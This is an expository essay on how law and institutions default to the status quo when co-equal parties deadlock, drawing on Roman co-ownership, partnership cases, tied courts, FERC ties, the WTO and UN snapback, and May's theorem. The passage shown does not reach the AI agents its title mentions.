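# Inaction as the law's fallback when equal parties disagree, and what it implies for shared AI agents

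## Equal parties, deadlock and the rule that nothing changes

When people with equal power over something cannot agree what to do with it, the law often leaves it as it is. A proposal fails if only half the board supports it. A co-owner may not build on shared land if the other owner objects, and neither partner in a two-person firm can hire staff if the other refuses. These rules are seldom discussed together because meeting procedure, property and partnership each have their own textbooks. But they have a common structure, and the rules for owners and partners both descend from the Roman law of co-ownership.

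The Association of Alaska School Boards (AASB) explains tied votes to its members with the example of a five-seat board that has one vacancy. A member moves to paint the walls blue and the vote is two to two, so the walls keep their old colour.

Suppose a couple has a joint bank account from which either can draw. If they fall out and each tells the bank not to pay the other, the bank will commonly stop paying either of them until both sign or a court gives an order.

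In the last case, two separated parents share responsibility for a daughter. One wants to move her to a different school in September, and the other refuses. Until they agree or a court rules, she stays at her current school.

The people in these cases are *co-equal parties*, meaning they hold the same decision power over one thing and none can overrule another. Only their decision power has to be equal. The English judge Nathaniel Lindley notes in *A Treatise on the Law of Partnership* that partners have equal powers of management unless they agree otherwise, even where one owns a much larger share of the firm. A *deadlock* is a disagreement between co-equal parties that their decision rule cannot settle. Five directors may disagree at every meeting without ever reaching a deadlock, because a three-to-two vote settles each disagreement.

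A *fallback* is what happens to the disputed matter if the parties never agree. Every shared arrangement has one, even if nobody wrote it down, because the walls will be some colour next month and the child will go to some school. In all three cases the fallback is the *no-change rule*, under which nobody may carry out a proposed act while a co-equal party objects. The state of affairs this rule protects is the *status quo*. Although the rule's effect is that nothing happens, somebody still has to enforce it against the parent who would like to enrol the child tomorrow.

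### Why a tied motion fails

The tied vote is the simplest case, because the result follows from the definition of a majority. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of meeting procedure that most school boards follow, define a majority as "more than half" of the votes cast. If *y* members vote yes and *n* vote no, the motion passes only when *y* is greater than (*y* + *n*)/2, which is the same as saying that *y* is greater than *n*. When the two numbers are equal the condition fails, and so does the motion. No special rule about ties is necessary. (The manual warns against the popular formula "50 percent plus one". With 17 votes cast that would demand 9½, and a motion with 9 votes to 8 would wrongly fail.)

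Under this definition, supporters of a motion need more than half of the votes to pass it, while opponents need only half to block it. In a body of a hundred, it takes 51 votes to pass a motion and 50 to block it, a difference that hardly matters. With four voters, it takes three to pass and two to block. With two voters, it takes both to pass and one to block, so majority rule requires unanimity and each voter holds a *veto*, the power of one co-equal party to stop an act by refusing consent.

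Abstentions can make a motion harder to pass. In *Tie Vote Fails*, an article for Alaskan school boards, the meeting-procedure specialist Macfarlane considers a board of five on which one member must abstain because of a conflict of interest and the others split two against two. The motion fails because it lacks a majority of the votes cast. It also fails because the Alaskan sample bylaws require a majority of the whole membership, which on a board of five is three votes. Even a vote of two to one would fall short under that rule, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, as Robert's Rules of Order also notes. The sample bylaws also count an abstaining member as agreeing with the majority of those who vote. A tie has no majority, but Macfarlane counts the abstainer with the members who voted no because their side prevails.

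The chair of a large assembly ordinarily does not vote, but may do so when one vote would change the result. If the votes are tied, the chair can vote yes and carry the motion. If the yes side is one vote ahead, the chair can vote no and create a tie, which defeats the motion even though more of the other members supported it than opposed it. A two-thirds requirement gives opponents a larger advantage, since 34 of 101 voters can defeat the other 67. A unanimity rule gives them the largest, since a single objection defeats the motion.

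A tied vote defeats the motion without settling the disagreement. If one of the four board members had instead moved to keep the old colour, that motion would also have tied and failed. In both cases the walls keep the old colour because the fallback is that nothing changes, not because the board resolved to keep it.

### The Roman co-owner

Roman jurists reached a similar result for property without counting votes. The rule is recorded in the Digest, the collection of earlier legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In one passage (Digest 10.3.28), Papinian, writing around the year 200, cites the first-century jurist Sabinus, who held that no joint owner can lawfully do anything with common property "without the consent of the other" (translated in Scott 1932, *The Digest or Pandects*). Papinian concluded from this that each owner has a right to prevent the other from acting.

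Scott's phrase is looser than the Latin *invito altero*, "against the will of the other". The Supreme Court of Louisiana translated the Latin more closely in *Gulf Refining Co. v. Carroll* (1919), as "against the will of, or in opposition to, the other". The two versions would produce different results when a co-owner says nothing. A rule requiring consent would block the act, while a rule forbidding only acts against the other's will would let an owner begin work and continue until the other objects.

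The rest of Papinian's passage fits the second reading. If a co-owner could have stopped a building but did not, they cannot have it pulled down afterwards and can claim only compensation, in the lawsuit that divides the common property. A co-owner who agreed to the building cannot claim even that. But if the work harmed a co-owner who was away at the time, the builder must remove it. The Roman veto was therefore a power to stop an act in time, with only a limited power to undo it afterwards.

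Papinian sided with the objector because, he wrote, where the parties are in an equal position, the one who forbids has the stronger case (*in re pari potiorem causam esse prohibentis*). He presented the point as settled and did not argue for it. Scott's translation keeps the idea of *pari*, "equal" ("where parties are in the same position"), but the Latin that the Louisiana judges printed omits the word. So does the maxim that later lawyers drew from the passage, *in re communi melior est conditio prohibentis* ("in a common thing, the one who forbids is in the better position"). The maxim makes the veto look like a feature of shared property, whereas Papinian had connected it with the equal standing of the people involved. His version therefore also covers equals who share authority over something that nobody owns.

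The Louisiana dispute shows how strong the veto can be. A father sold his son an undivided half of a plantation, meaning a half share in every part of it and no particular field. The son granted an oil company a lease on his half. Someone then found oil nearby, the terms of the lease began to look poor, and father and son tried to escape it. The court held that the company could not drill against the father's wishes. The son had no right to exploit the land for oil on his own, so he had none to pass on, and wherever the company sank a well, the spot would belong to the father as much as to the son. The judges spoke of a "right of veto" and quoted French commentators who held that one co-owner can prevent any innovation, however advantageous and however much all the others want it. Numbers count for nothing under this rule, and one owner against nine prevails. (In their own reasoning the judges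 slipped back to asking for the co-owner's consent, "implied or express", which suggests how easily the two readings of the Roman text run together.)

Two limits kept the veto from causing permanent deadlock. Gerkens (2026), in *From the rule of ambitus to the paries communis*, a study of shared walls between Roman houses, explains that a neighbour's right to forbid ended when the wall needed rebuilding. Any co-owner could also sue to have the common property divided. According to the jurist Paulus, an agreement never to divide it had no force, although owners could bind themselves for a limited time if this benefited the property. The Louisiana judges connected the right to divide with the veto, reasoning that because each owner can veto the other, neither has to remain a co-owner.

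### From owners to partners

Lindley carried the Roman maxim into partnership law, and his is the version that common-law judges quote. He says partners must follow their agreement if it covers the dispute. Otherwise, he separates disputes about the ordinary running of the business from disputes about taking the firm into something new. He settles ordinary disputes by looking to the existing state of things, so if the partners are equally divided, "those who forbid a change must have their way". He cites the Latin maxim as his authority and gives two examples. One partner cannot hire a new servant or dismiss an old one against the other's will, or insist on renewing the lease of the firm's premises when it runs out and carrying on at the old address.

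Papinian's rule covered doing anything at all with the common thing, whereas Lindley's covers changes. A plot of land can lie idle while its owners quarrel, but a firm buys, sells and pays wages every day, and a partner who could veto each of those acts could close it by objecting. The servant example fits Lindley's wording well, since the staff stays the same whichever partner objects, but the lease example fits it badly. The partner who wanted to stay at the old address lost, and it takes some effort to see staying as the change.

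Where the partners are unequally divided on an ordinary matter, Lindley thinks the minority must give way, though he admits he knows of no clear authority for this. Otherwise, he reasons, one dissenter could forbid every change, even in trifling details, and perhaps bring the firm to a deadlock that only dissolution could remedy. Lindley finds this result unworkable in a firm of three but accepts it in a firm of two, because two partners who disagree have no majority to turn to.

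In the other kind of dispute the veto applies in full again, and no majority, however large, can take the firm into a new line of business against one partner's will. Lindley's main example is *Natusch v. Irving*, from 1824. A company with fifty thousand shares, formed to sell fire and life insurance, began to insure ships as well. A holder of fifteen shares objected, and the directors offered to return his deposit with interest. Lord Eldon, the judge, held that they could not buy off the objection, because the shareholder had joined a particular business and could hold the others to it. The shareholder obtained an order stopping the marine insurance. Eldon also warned that partners who knowingly let the others start a new venture could hardly expect the court to stop it later, which resembles Papinian's rule about the finished building.

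Lindley's sentence is still in use. In *Summers v. Dooley* (1971), the Idaho Supreme Court relied on it to rule against one of two partners in a rubbish-collection business who had hired a helper over the other's objection.

### Other ways to end a deadlock

Equality alone does not dictate the no-change rule, and the law could choose other fallbacks. It could let either party act alone, which favours whoever moves first. Partnership law does this in part, since outsiders may generally treat each partner as the firm's agent for its usual business, whatever the partners have said to each other in private. The law could also give the decision to a third person. Auerbach (2021) observes that a community association's governing documents may give the president a deciding vote when the board ties, and *Robert's Rules of Order* describes its own provisions as default rules, which bylaws can replace.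 The French commentators in the Louisiana case rejected outside decisions for co-owners because they thought a judge who imposed his own view of the best use of the land would violate the right of ownership. The parties could also draw lots. The Roman jurist Gaius recommended this for heirs with equal shares who could not agree who should keep the estate's documents, and he also allowed them to choose a friend as keeper or to deposit the papers in a temple. Ulpian, another jurist, disapproved of giving the documents to the highest bidder. Finally, the law can end the relationship, as it does when it divides common land or dissolves a firm. In *Re Yenidje Tobacco Co Ltd* (1916) the English Court of Appeal upheld an order to wind up a company after finding a "complete deadlock" in what was really a partnership in the form of a company.

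## What counts as doing nothing

Applying the no-change rule requires deciding which party is asking for a change, and each will usually say it is the other. Two American courts reached opposite conclusions on this question for firms of two equal partners, under almost identical statutes.

*Summers v. Dooley* was an Idaho dispute between two partners in a rubbish-collection business over hiring a helper. They had started the business in 1958 and did the work themselves. A partner who could not work had to supply a replacement at his own expense, as Dooley did from 1962. In 1966 Summers asked Dooley to agree to hire a third man, and Dooley refused. Summers hired one anyway and paid him out of his own pocket. In October 1967 he sued Dooley for $6,000, claiming to have spent more than $11,000. The trial court allowed him half of a single expense of $966.72, and the Idaho Supreme Court agreed.

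The judges relied on the Uniform Partnership Act, a model law that Idaho had adopted. Under the Act, a difference over "ordinary matters" in the business "may be decided by a majority of the partners". The judges read *may* as *must*, and since one partner out of two is not a majority, Summers had no authority to hire. Summers argued, reasonably, that Dooley had kept the profits from the third man's work and could hardly deny that the firm needed him. The judges answered that Dooley had objected all along and that Summers had spent the money for his own benefit.

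The other case is *National Biscuit Co. v. Stroud* (1959). Stroud and Freeman were partners in a grocery. Stroud told the biscuit company, which supplied the shop's bread, that he would not be personally responsible for any more of it. Several months later Freeman ordered more, and the company delivered $171.04 worth between 6 and 25 February 1956. The partners dissolved the firm on 25 February. Stroud took over most of its assets and responsibility for paying its debts, but he refused to pay for the bread. The North Carolina Supreme Court held that Freeman's orders bound both the firm and Stroud.

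The North Carolina judges applied the same sentence about majorities to the objector. Stroud needed a majority to restrict Freeman's power to buy bread, and he "was not, and could not be", a majority of two. The Idaho court had instead required a majority from the partner who wanted to act. Since neither partner in a firm of two can have a majority, the result depends on which of them the court thinks needs one.

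### Did both courts protect the usual course of business?

A natural way to reconcile the cases is to read each court as protecting the firm's usual course. Adding a third man to collect rubbish was a change because two men had been doing the work, whereas buying bread was not a change because the shop already sold it. This reading also fits Lindley's sentence about letting those who forbid a change have their way, because Stroud was trying to forbid something the shop already did.

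A careful lawyer might not push this reading too far, because the usual course depends on how one describes it. The Idaho judges applied the clause on ordinary matters, so they treated hiring as ordinary business, and they still ruled against Summers. Dooley's replacement, an outsider, had already been doing some of the work for four years. The change was that Summers brought in an extra man and charged the firm for him. That departed from the usual course if the course was "collecting rubbish with two men", but not if it was "collecting rubbish with as many men as the round needs".

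The grocery raises a similar difficulty. Stroud gave his notice months before the February orders, and the judges mention no deliveries in between. If there were none, the shop had stopped buying the company's bread by the start of February, and Freeman changed that by ordering more. The judges instead considered the type of business and found that buying bread was an ordinary part of running a grocery.

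The two claimants were also in different positions. Summers was a partner who wanted his money back, while the biscuit company was an outsider that had delivered goods, and partnership law gives outsiders more protection. But that protection does not cover an outsider who knows that a partner lacks authority, and Stroud had warned the company. The judges in the biscuit case therefore still had to decide whether Freeman had authority despite his partner's objection. They acknowledged that some legal authorities took the contrary view, and one judge dissented.

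What counts as doing nothing depends on the date a court chooses as well as on how it describes the situation. By October 1967 the third man had been working for Summers for more than a year. Lindley's rule stops one partner from dismissing an old servant against the other's will, so it would have protected the man's job if the firm had by then accepted him as its employee and Dooley had proposed to dismiss him.

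### When judges divide equally

Courts face the same question when an even number of judges splits evenly. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic answer in *Durant v. Essex Company*, from its December 1868 term. Durant had sued the company over some real estate in 1847 and lost. He appealed, and the Supreme Court divided equally and affirmed the judgment against him. Durant then sued again over the same matter, arguing that an equally divided court had decided nothing, so no court of last resort had yet ruled on his case.

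Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, rejected this. He explained that equally divided judges can take no affirmative action, and that the effect depends on what they are asked to do. If the case needs an order to proceed, it stops. If one party asks them to set aside an existing order, the request fails and the order remains in full force. Someone who appeals is always asking for a reversal, so a tie leaves the earlier judgment standing.

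Field illustrated the point with old English cases. In *Iveson v. Moore*, a plaintiff had won a verdict and was due to receive judgment unless the defendant showed a reason against it. The defendant then obtained a second provisional order, which held up the judgment unless the plaintiff showed a reason against the order. The plaintiff asked the judges to remove it, but they split equally, so the order stayed and he could not have his judgment. The judges remarked that he could have had it if they had split on the earlier motion. In *Chapman v. Lamphire*, the judges split two against two, but nobody had obtained an order to hold up the judgment, so the plaintiff got it.

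The judges split the same way in both cases, but the court papers already on file when they tied were different. A provisional order doesn't decide who is right, but it can become the status quo that a later tie protects.

Field also addressed the idea that the wording of the question matters. When the House of Lords sat as a court, it always asked whether it should reverse the judgment, and some lawyers thought its practice on ties came from this wording. Field replied that every appeal court faces that question, however it phrases it. His answer works for appeals because the lower court's judgment is a convenient baseline that is written and dated, and both sides know what it says.

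Without such a baseline, the judges may be stuck. Field's example was a demurrer, an objection that a claim would fail in law even if all its facts were true. He noted that if a court has no settled practice for ties on demurrers, judges who disagree about the objection may also disagree about the effect of their tie. This had happened to his own Court the term before, in a suit between Virginia and West Virginia. English law once had an elaborate procedure for breaking ties. Under a 1340 statute of Edward III, a tie in one of the main courts sent the case to all the judges of England, and a tie among them sent it to Parliament, where a prelate, two earls and two barons would settle it with the help of the king's advisers.

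A tied appeal also settles more than a tied vote on a school board. The board member who wanted blue walls can propose them again, but Durant could not bring his claim again, because the judgment bound him as firmly as a unanimous one would have. The tie did not set a precedent for other cases.

### The party who moves first

Most people who share something have no court judgment to serve as a baseline, so one of them can change the situation before the other objects and then appeal to the no-change rule. A parent who moves a child to a new school on Monday can argue on Tuesday that the child needs stability. If the baseline is the present state, the rule rewards whoever acts first and gives each party a reason to act before talking to the other.

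Judges have the most experience with this problem in disputes over interim injunctions, which American lawyers call preliminary injunctions. These orders tell a party what to do, or not to do, until the court decides the case. The parties are often not co-equal in this report's sense, since one may be a government and the other a citizen. But the judge does not yet know who is right, and so similarly needs a holding position. The Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* explains that, in theory, these orders are meant to preserve the status quo while the case is pending.

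Many American courts define the status quo as "the last, uncontested status which preceded the pending controversy", so the judge looks back past the disputed act to the last point when nobody was complaining. In *GoTo.com v. Walt Disney* (2000), Disney was already using the disputed logo when the case reached the judges. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took the status quo to be the situation before Disney started using it. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody could bring such a suit once the infringement had begun.

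The baseline date can affect how strong a case the claimant needs. American courts demand more evidence for a "mandatory" order, which goes well beyond keeping things as they are, than for an order that forbids a change. In the Ninth Circuit's *Whitfield v. Mullin* (2026), a ruling that does not bind later courts, one job had three possible baselines. Daryl Whitfield, a disabled import specialist at the US customs agency, examined goods in person one day a week until 2020. During the pandemic he worked entirely from home. In April 2022 his team went back to one day a week in person, and in March 2025 the agency ordered everyone back full time. Whitfield sued that May and asked for an order sparing him from reporting to the office.

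The trial judge thought Whitfield was asking for a mandatory order, applied the stricter test and refused. The appeal judges disagreed. Whitfield had first contested the return to the office in March 2022, while everyone was still at home, so the last uncontested status was fully remote work. Because the order he wanted would only preserve that status, they sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the ordinary test.

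Had Whitfield accepted one day a week and objected only to the full-time order, the same test would have made one day a week the baseline. So an early objection can fix the baseline at a favourable moment, even when, as here, that moment came during an emergency that nobody expected to last. Still, the test has a clear advantage over using the present state as the baseline, because a party cannot improve its position by acting after the other has objected.

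### Judges who doubt that there is a status quo

Some American judges have concluded that no general definition of the status quo will work. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2024), a dispute over a state immigration law, Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the status quo a "tricky metric". She noted that some appeal courts had defined it as the position before the challenged law, and others as the position before a court intervened. She cited Ninth Circuit decisions, eleven years apart, for both definitions. In the Texas case, she could think of three possible dates for the status quo: the day before Texas passed the law, the day before the lawsuit, and the day the state's appeal was docketed.

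A month later Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Barrett, went further in *Labrador v. Poe*, where the U.S. Supreme Court considered an order blocking an Idaho law. He listed four possible meanings of the status quo: the position before the law, the position after it but before any court order, the position after the trial court's ruling, and the position after the appeal court's. He thought each one defensible and saw no principled reason to use the same one in every case. If courts always used the position before the new law, they would block some plainly valid laws for years, and if they always used the position after it, governments would enforce some plainly invalid ones for just as long.

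Kavanaugh's solution is to ask who is likely to win in the end. That may suit a court, which eventually has to decide the case. It is less useful to anyone who adopted the no-change rule to avoid judging which party is right.

Judges still disagree about what counts as doing nothing. In the D.C. Circuit's *Kingdom v. Trump* (2026), prisoners had obtained an order that the federal Bureau of Prisons keep giving them medical care while they challenged its policies. The majority suspended the order at the government's request. Judge Cornelia Pillard, dissenting, wrote that the order "maintains the status quo", because it only required the bureau to continue the care it had been providing. Staff would have to act every day to comply, but on Pillard's view the change would come when they stopped providing care.

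Undoing a change takes action too. In 2024 the US government settled a lawsuit by promising not to deport certain young asylum seekers until it had decided their applications. In March 2025 it sent one of them, a 20-year-old Venezuelan, to a prison in El Salvador. A trial judge ordered it to help bring him back, including by making a good-faith request to El Salvador. The Fourth Circuit's *J.O.P. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2025) left that order in force, with one judge dissenting. Judge DeAndrea Benjamin drew on a similar case, in which the same court had ruled that the government could not "do essentially nothing" to return a man it had wrongly deported. These rulings enforced existing obligations and were not interim orders about the status quo. But they show that it would be odd to let a party that has broken an agreement call its later inaction neutral.

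Scholars have proposed dropping the search for the right date. Thomas Lee criticised the status quo doctrine in 2001. Samuel Bray's *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes the interim injunction as a "hold in place" order, meant to stop the parties from undermining remedies the court may need later. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray 2026) develops this view. His examples of acts that would limit what the court could later order include selling a disputed pet and knocking down a disputed house.

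Bray would have the judge compare the losses each side could suffer that could not be repaired later. For the claimant, these are the losses from doing nothing that a later judgment could not make good, weighted by how likely the court is to need the remedy in question. For the defendant, they are the losses that nobody could repair if the judge stepped in and the order proved to be a mistake. Money can take some losses out of the comparison on either side, since the claimant may have to put up security against a wrongly granted order and the defendant can offer a bond to avoid one. The judge can also make the order for a day or a month and reconsider it as facts come in.

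Asking about losses is arguably more useful than searching for the true status quo, because it does not require choosing a date at which to fix the status quo. It still requires judgment, since someone has to estimate the losses, and Bray keeps the parties' chances of winning in the calculation.

### One cottage under three baselines

An invented case shows how much the baselines can differ. Two sisters, Marta and Ines, own a holiday cottage equally. For ten years they have rented it by the week to summer visitors and left it empty in winter. In January they agree to take no bookings for the coming summer, because they may sell. In May, while Ines is abroad, Marta rents the cottage to a tenant by the month. Ines returns on 1 June and objects, but Marta refuses to end the tenancy.

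If the baseline is the present state, the tenant stays. That makes Ines the one who wants a change, and Marta can veto it. Keeping things as they are still takes work, because somebody has to collect the rent and repair the boiler.

If the baseline is the usual course, the tenant leaves and the sisters open the cottage to weekly visitors, which neither of them wants. The usual course is a good guide for a shop that has to keep trading while its owners argue, but the sisters had agreed to suspend theirs.

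If the baseline is the last agreed state, the cottage should be empty. Marta has to end the tenancy, though the tenant may have rights that no rule between the sisters can remove. This baseline seems the fairest of the three, since an empty cottage is the only arrangement both sisters chose for this summer, and Marta gains nothing by having acted while Ines was away. It also requires the most action on 1 June.

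Small changes to the story alter the answer. If Ines knew about the tenant in May and said nothing until September, the tenancy looks much more like an uncontested state, and Papinian would probably have left her with a claim for compensation. If a buyer wants the cottage empty by July, Bray's approach matters, because Marta can hand over half the rent later but cannot easily replace a lost buyer. If the agreement covered only the summer, the sisters have no agreed state from the autumn on.

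### Changes that happen by themselves

A *lapse* is a change that happens because nobody acts before a deadline or expiry. Lindley's partners faced one when their lease was ending, and the partner who refused to renew could make the firm move by doing nothing. A separated couple also faces one when their frozen embryos have a ten-year storage limit.

A rule that neither party may act without the other usually gives the same result as a rule that keeps things as they are. The results differ when something will lapse unless the parties act by a deadline. Under the first rule, a party who wants the lapse can get it by refusing to cooperate, while a party who wants to prevent it needs the other's permission to act.

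Court orders lapse as well. Under the American Prison Litigation Reform Act, interim orders about prison conditions expire after 90 days unless the judge takes further steps. In one case a Fifth Circuit judge complained that such orders had expired before the appeal court could review them. Public funding also lapses when legislators do not renew it. In October 2025 US Justice Department lawyers, citing a "lapse of appropriations", asked the Fourth Circuit for more time to file a response, and the judges refused.

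Legislators can also deliberately write a deadline into a law so that a deadlock produces a change. Under section 205(d) of the US Federal Power Act, an electricity company that wants to change its rates gives 60 days' notice to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Unless the commission acts in that time, the new rate can take effect. FERC has five seats and decides by majority vote, but only three members are needed for a meeting, so four commissioners can meet and split two to two. Such a split lets the new rate take effect, whereas on a school board it would defeat the proposal.

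In 2021 a two-two split at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) allowed a rule change at PJM, which runs the electricity grid for about fifty million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which generators offer to have power available in future years. In 2019 FERC had ordered it, by two votes to one, to apply a minimum price to bids from generators with state subsidies. On 30 July 2021 PJM filed a much narrower rule. According to its notice, FERC issued no order "because the Commissioners are divided two against two", and the narrower rule came into force that September. Ordering PJM to change the 2019 rule would have taken a majority, but once PJM had filed a replacement, two commissioners were enough to let it take effect.

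The objectors asked for a rehearing. FERC again issued no order, and after thirty days this legally counted as a refusal. The new rule, which had taken effect because FERC failed to act the first time, therefore stayed in force.

The objectors then went to court, where the question was whether judges could review a decision that nobody had made. In 2016, in a case about an earlier tie, the D.C. Circuit had decided that judges could not, and said that any unfairness was for Congress to fix. Congress did so in 2018 by adding section 205(g) to the Act. If the commissioners tie and the 60 days run out, the law now treats this as an order accepting the change, and each commissioner must write down their reasons.

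In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit for the first time reviewed what it called "action by inaction" under the new section. Groups representing the generators argued that a court must always strike down the result of a deadlock as arbitrary, because a deadlocked commission has no reasons of its own. The judges rejected this argument because it would let anyone cancel a rate change by suing, which would undo the 60-day rule that Congress had kept. They instead examined the commissioners' written statements, applied the usual lenient standard and upheld the new rule.

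The written statements are a modest but useful safeguard. Without them, two commissioners could get the result they wanted by waiting and never explain why.

### Reversing the question

International bodies have done something similar by changing the question put to a vote. Under the old world trade rules, a dispute panel's ruling took effect only if every member government agreed to adopt it, so the loser could block it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree not to or one of the parties appeals. Rejecting a report would require the agreement of the government that won, so adoption is nearly automatic.

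But the WTO kept the old rule for appointing the seven judges of its Appellate Body, under which a single objection can block an appointment. The United States, unhappy with how the body was deciding cases, objected repeatedly while the existing judges' terms ran out. By December 2019 only one judge was left, and an appeal needs three. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government that lost before a panel could now block the ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. This restored the veto over rulings that the WTO's founders had removed.

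The United States only had to withhold consent while the terms of office ran out. It did not have to propose abolishing appeals, which other governments would have refused.

The Security Council's sanctions on Iran are a more deliberate example. In 2015 the Council lifted its earlier sanctions as part of the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Resolution 2231 also included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. If a party to the agreement reported serious violations, the Council had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the sanctions returned.

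France, Germany and the United Kingdom made such a report on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that the procedure was valid.

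The drafts lost heavily, so this was not a tie, and the Council's members are not equals, since five have a veto that the other ten lack. The diplomats designed the fallback in 2015 with those vetoes in mind. Russia or China could have blocked a proposal to restore sanctions, so the diplomats had the Council vote on continuing the relief instead, which a Western veto would be enough to end. None of the five could then veto the return of sanctions.

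Acting and changing are therefore separate matters, and the cases above fall into all four combinations:

| | Things stay as they were | Things change |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone acts** | Freeman goes on buying bread for the grocery. Prison staff continue a prisoner's medical care. | Summers hires a third man. Marta lets the cottage to a tenant. |
| **Nobody acts** | The board ties and the walls keep their colour. The appeal judges split and the earlier judgment stands. | The commissioners tie and PJM's new rule takes effect. The Council passes no resolution and the sanctions return. |

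## The argument for leaving things as they are, and the test of frozen embryos

Neither Papinian nor Lindley argued for the no-change rule. Later judges and political theorists gave reasons for it, usually several at once, that come down to four premises. The first is *equality*, that neither co-equal party may overrule the other. The second is *authority*, that two people who hold a power jointly must both agree to use it. The third is *reversibility*, that waiting keeps both outcomes open while acting closes one off. The fourth is *neutrality*, that a court takes no side when it leaves things alone. Each premise faces a serious objection, and divorce courts have had to decide how much weight to give each in disputes over frozen embryos.

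### Equal people and unequal options

Equality explains why neither party should decide alone, but not why the objector should win. Under the no-change rule, whoever likes things as they are wins every dispute without having to persuade anybody, as the two board members who disliked blue walls did.

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May published a theorem that shows what kind of inequality this is. He considered a group choosing between two options, which here are a change and the present state. Each person votes +1 for the change, −1 for the present state or 0 if indifferent. A decision rule turns the list of votes into a group result, which is also +1, −1 or 0, with 0 meaning a tie. May wanted a rule with four properties:

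1. It gives exactly one result for every possible list of votes.
2. It treats the voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap votes.
3. It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if everybody reverses their vote.
4. It responds to support. If the result is a tie or favours one option, and one voter moves towards that option, the option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule has all four properties and that no other rule does.

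Let *r* be the result when Marta votes for a change and Ines votes against it. If the sisters swap votes, the result is still *r*, because the rule treats the voters alike. But swapping their votes also reverses each vote, so the result must also be −*r*, because the rule treats the options alike. Since *r* equals −*r*, it must be zero. A rule that treats both sisters and both options alike must therefore produce a tie when they disagree.

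A tie doesn't settle what happens to the cottage, and any fixed rule for breaking it favours either a person or an option. Letting the older sister decide favours her, while the no-change rule, under which "no" prevails, treats the people equally but favours one option. Drawing lots, as Gaius suggested for quarrelling heirs, avoids both kinds of favouritism but leaves the matter to luck.

A defender of the no-change rule can reply that people, not options, have a claim to equal treatment, and that the sister who loses as a proposer in March may win as an objector in April. In 1969 the American political scientist Douglas Rae worked out how often a voter should expect to lose under different rules. To apply his method to the sisters, suppose each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the other. Under the no-change rule, Marta loses when she wants a change and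 Ines doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. If either sister could act alone, Marta would lose when Ines wants a change and she doesn't, which also happens a quarter of the time. On these assumptions the no-change rule is fair, but so is a rule that lets either sister act alone. The reply also fails when one party nearly always prefers the present state, or when the parties will only ever have one dispute, as when a couple divides its embryos.

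### A power that takes two

A better reason why the objector should win is that neither party has the authority to act alone. If a safe has two locks and two people hold one key each, the one who refuses to turn a key does not overrule the other, who never had the power to open it alone. The Louisiana court reasoned this way when it held that a son who owned half a plantation had no drilling rights of his own to lease.

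However, keeping things as they are also uses what is shared. A firm that goes on buying bread is spending both partners' money without asking the unwilling partner to consent again. Lindley's rule lets a partner veto only changes, so the present arrangement can continue without the consent that every alternative requires.

One can defend the exemption by saying that both parties once agreed to the present arrangement, and that their consent lasts until they withdraw it together. This defence works well for wall paint and bread, but less well when the parties agreed for a purpose that has since ended, as when a couple creates embryos to have children together and then divorces. It also does not settle whether consent that both gave years ago can authorise a new act now that one of them has changed their mind.

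### The carriage with no sign

In *Political Argument* (1965), the British political philosopher Brian Barry gave an example that undermines the claim that leaving things as they are is neutral. Five travellers share a railway carriage with no sign about smoking. Some want to smoke and the others dislike smoke. The rule could be that anyone may smoke until all five agree to a ban, or that nobody may smoke until all five agree to allow it. Both are no-change rules, and they give opposite results. A sign on the window would make one of them the obvious choice, but without a sign, calling either one neutral assumes the answer. Barry thought the travellers would naturally take a vote, which cannot settle a disagreement between only two people.

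Barry's book criticised *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock judged voting rules against the benchmark of unanimity. They reasoned that people bear costs when a group acts against their wishes, and that these costs fall as the required number of votes rises. Under unanimity they reach zero, because anyone can block a harmful proposal. But the cost of reaching agreement, in time and effort, rises with the required number. In their view, the best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

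Rae criticized the benchmark in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), arguing that a group's failure to act can also harm people. If action requires everyone's agreement, one person can impose inaction on all the others without their consent. The present state may also get worse while nobody decides, which Rae called "utility drift". A veto therefore protects people from harmful decisions but not from harm that occurs because no decision is made.

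Tullock replied in the same journal. He and Buchanan had already set out a defence in their book. They did not recommend unanimity for everyday business, because agreement takes too much time and effort to reach. They also argued that if supporters gain more from a change than the objector loses, they can pay the objector to accept it, so a veto need not block an improvement. This second argument assumes that bargaining is easy and that the objector asks for no more than the loss, which a person with a veto has little reason to do. Even if both assumptions hold, the supporters of change are the ones who pay. The argument shows that a group with vetoes can still reach good results, but not that the starting point was neutral.

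Even if these objections are right, a judge who leaves a child at her present school at least need not decide which school is better. The judge's reasons are neutral, though the effect favours one parent. That neutrality may be enough to justify the decision for judges who doubt that they should be choosing schools at all.

### Turning the present state round

People also tend to overrate whatever they have now. In 1991, the economists Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo reported a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among packages that combined different prices with different numbers of power cuts. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred the package they already had, and so did about 58% of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% in either group preferred what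 the other group had.

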